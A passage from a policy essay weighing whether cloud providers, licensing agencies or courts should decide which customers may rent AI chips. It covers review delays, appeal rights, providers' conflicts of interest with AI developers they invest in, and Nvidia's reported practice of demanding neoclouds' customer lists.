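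At $5 per chip-hour, a delay that leaves 4,000 H100s idle costs the provider $480,000 a day in lost revenue, or $6.7 million over two weeks. A 210-day review, at the slow end of the banks' range, would take more than twice as long as Norvale's whole rental. The provider could instead release a few chips while it finished checking, much as BSA wanted customers to be able to use their accounts during verification. Releasing 100 H100s for two weeks would let Norvale's engineers set up and test their software, and it would limit the risk because they could do less than half of 1% of the planned training.

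Reporting lets an agency with more information make the decision, but only if it reads the report in time. It also tempts providers to report everyone, as banks may do. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have told the department each year how many accounts they had refused to open and how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Those totals could help a regulator notice a provider that never refuses anyone, or one that refuses far more customers than its competitors.

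Whether a provider should refuse a customer at the start or cut it off later depends partly on what the customer is doing. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, so a mistaken interruption wastes time but may not destroy the work. If a company is running a finished model for hospitals, stopping its machines without warning could do serious harm. A provider should need much stronger evidence to cut off that kind of customer than to refuse a new order.

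Left to decide for themselves, cloud providers would probably be too strict with small customers and too lenient with the largest ones, whom safety checks are mainly meant for. Refusing a small customer from an unfamiliar country loses a provider little money and avoids a possible fine, but a customer offering hundreds of millions of dollars is very hard to turn down.

### Provider, agency or court

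A provider can decide fastest and already has the customer's records. But it can generally refuse a new order without giving a reason, so a rejected customer's main protection is being able to try another provider. Sharing information among providers would help catch orders split between them, but it would weaken that protection because one provider's mistake could lead all the others to refuse the same customer. Any shared warning list would therefore need to let customers see and correct their own entries.

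A licensing agency can compare requests across providers, use intelligence that no company has, and apply one standard to everybody, but it can be slow. US export regulations give applicants some protection. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to tell an applicant why it intends to deny a licence, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. After a denial, the applicant can appeal to a senior official in the same department. The courts have only a small role because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review. These protections go to the applicant, which is normally the exporter or the data centre. If the Bureau refuses to let the Malaysian operator assign 500 more H100s to its tenant, the operator gets the reasons and the right to appeal, while the tenant that loses the chips has to rely on the operator to argue the case.

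Agencies also need enough staff. The Commerce Department expected to spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications under its 2024 proposal. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to about $1 million. Either sum is small, but a licensing agency must estimate its workload accurately because customers cannot start work until it decides.

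The 2024 proposal would have let the department revoke a provider's exemption from identity checks at any time. The trade bodies Voci and BSA, whose members were at risk, both asked for written reasons and an appeal if the department denied or revoked an exemption. BSA also wanted a deadline for each decision. A customer refused chips on the government's instructions has at least as good a claim to the same rights.

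A court is the most independent of the three. It can hear both sides, test the evidence and award compensation where the law allows. Judges are well suited to deciding whether Norvale lied about who owned it, but much less suited to predicting whether a model that doesn't exist yet will be dangerous. Some of the evidence may be secret, and a full case could outlast the rental. Courts can act quickly in an emergency, though. An American federal judge can issue a temporary order without first hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days, and then has to hold a hearing if the order is to continue. An order in the first days of a 90-day training run could therefore prevent most of the run.

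These strengths fit together fairly well. A provider could pause a suspicious order for a few days under published rules, and an agency could then decide by a fixed date and give the customer its reasons. A court could review any refusal that lasted longer. The agency might sometimes have to withhold details, for example to protect an informant. American banks may not tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious-activity report. Complete secrecy would make less sense for a refusal, because the customer will notice that it hasn't received the chips. A short summary of the reasons would at least let an honest customer correct a mistaken name or explain its funding.

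### Providers that compete with their customers

Leaving the decision to providers is also a problem because several of the largest build AI themselves or own part of a company that does. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity and rights to some of the developers' revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit whom the developers worked with. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could affect other developers' access to computing power, make it harder for the partners to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked. They described these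 as risks and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

Later deals have complicated the relationships further. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which develops competing models.

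A duty to check customers could make these conflicts worse in three ways. A provider might approve a developer in which it had invested billions, since a refusal would reduce the value of that investment. It might use a safety concern as an excuse to delay a competitor, which outsiders would struggle to detect if chips were scarce anyway. It would also have a legal reason to ask a competitor how large its next training run would be and when it would finish, which the provider would want to know as a rival.

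There is little public evidence that providers have abused a safety check in these ways, partly because so few checks have existed. Providers also have a commercial reason to behave well, since mistreating one developer would scare off others. But too much money is involved to rely on that incentive. A government could require providers to keep the staff who do the checks separate from their sales and AI teams, and to have the most sensitive answers sent directly to an agency or an independent auditor. It could also let customers appeal a refusal by a provider that has a stake in a competitor. Someone other than the provider should decide on requests from its own AI teams and from developers it partly owns.

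Checks may also strengthen the companies that are already largest. A 2023 article in Interconnected noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were promoting know-your-customer (KYC) rules for the cloud, and argued that the rules would benefit them because big companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than new ones. The article still supported the idea, partly because large clouds already meet strict requirements for their banking customers and could spare AI start-ups the work. A high threshold for checks would weaken the objection, but specialist clouds such as CoreWeave would still need a compliance team to compete for the largest customers.

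### Nvidia's customer lists

Nvidia already makes some of these decisions, though no law requires it to. According to Faisal's account of a November 2026 report by The Information, Nvidia now requires specialist AI clouds, or "neoclouds", to list their customers and the capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. It can also take the chips back if the data centre is late. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements, so these details depend on The Information's reporting. They are consistent with The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, which describes how closely Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, watches the distribution of chips among cloud customers.

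Nvidia had been tightening its sales for months. In July it more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). Before the remote access rule came out, it reportedly told cloud providers that most of their business had to come from outside China. Faisal says this limited the share of chips they could rent to Chinese companies, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, says it limited the share of revenue. By late November, some sellers of Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply any cloud provider that rented even a little capacity to a Chinese company (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

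That is much stricter than the law. Under the remote access rule, a data centre abroad can rent 700 H100s to a Chinese-owned company without a licence, but under the sellers' policy it could lose its supply of chips for renting that company ten. The sellers are understandably cautious, because after a mistake they could lose their own access to Nvidia or face a penalty from Washington. But like the banks when they de-risked, they are avoiding a whole class of customers, in this case defined by nationality.

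Nvidia's demand has several advantages as a check on who gets compute. It covers clouds in many countries, and Nvidia could notice if the same customer appeared on several lists, which no single cloud can do. Nvidia also has a very effective sanction, because a cloud that lies may not get its next shipment. No government scheme so far has combined all these advantages.

But Nvidia may want the lists for reasons that have little to do with security. When chips are scarce, a list of real customers helps it distinguish genuine demand from orders by clouds that only hope to find customers. Taking chips back from a late data centre serves the same commercial purpose. Nvidia also has a large financial stake in the companies it is judging, as the title of The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* indicates. Its commitments include promises to buy up to $32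 billion of capacity from neoclouds, which depend partly on its own approval. A separate report claimed that Nvidia had told cloud providers they could lease its chips only to customers it approved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* says that Nvidia denied having paused the commitments scheme after complaints from its partners.

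Customers may never learn that their names are on a list. The Stored Communications Act restricts what American cloud providers can give the government, but it lets them give customer records, other than the contents of communications, to private companies. So a provider could face legal trouble for routinely sending the Commerce Department a name that the Act lets it give to Nvidia, though contracts and European privacy law may impose other limits. If Nvidia then withheld the chips because of that name, neither the provider nor its customer would have any general right to know why, or anyone outside Nvidia to appeal to.
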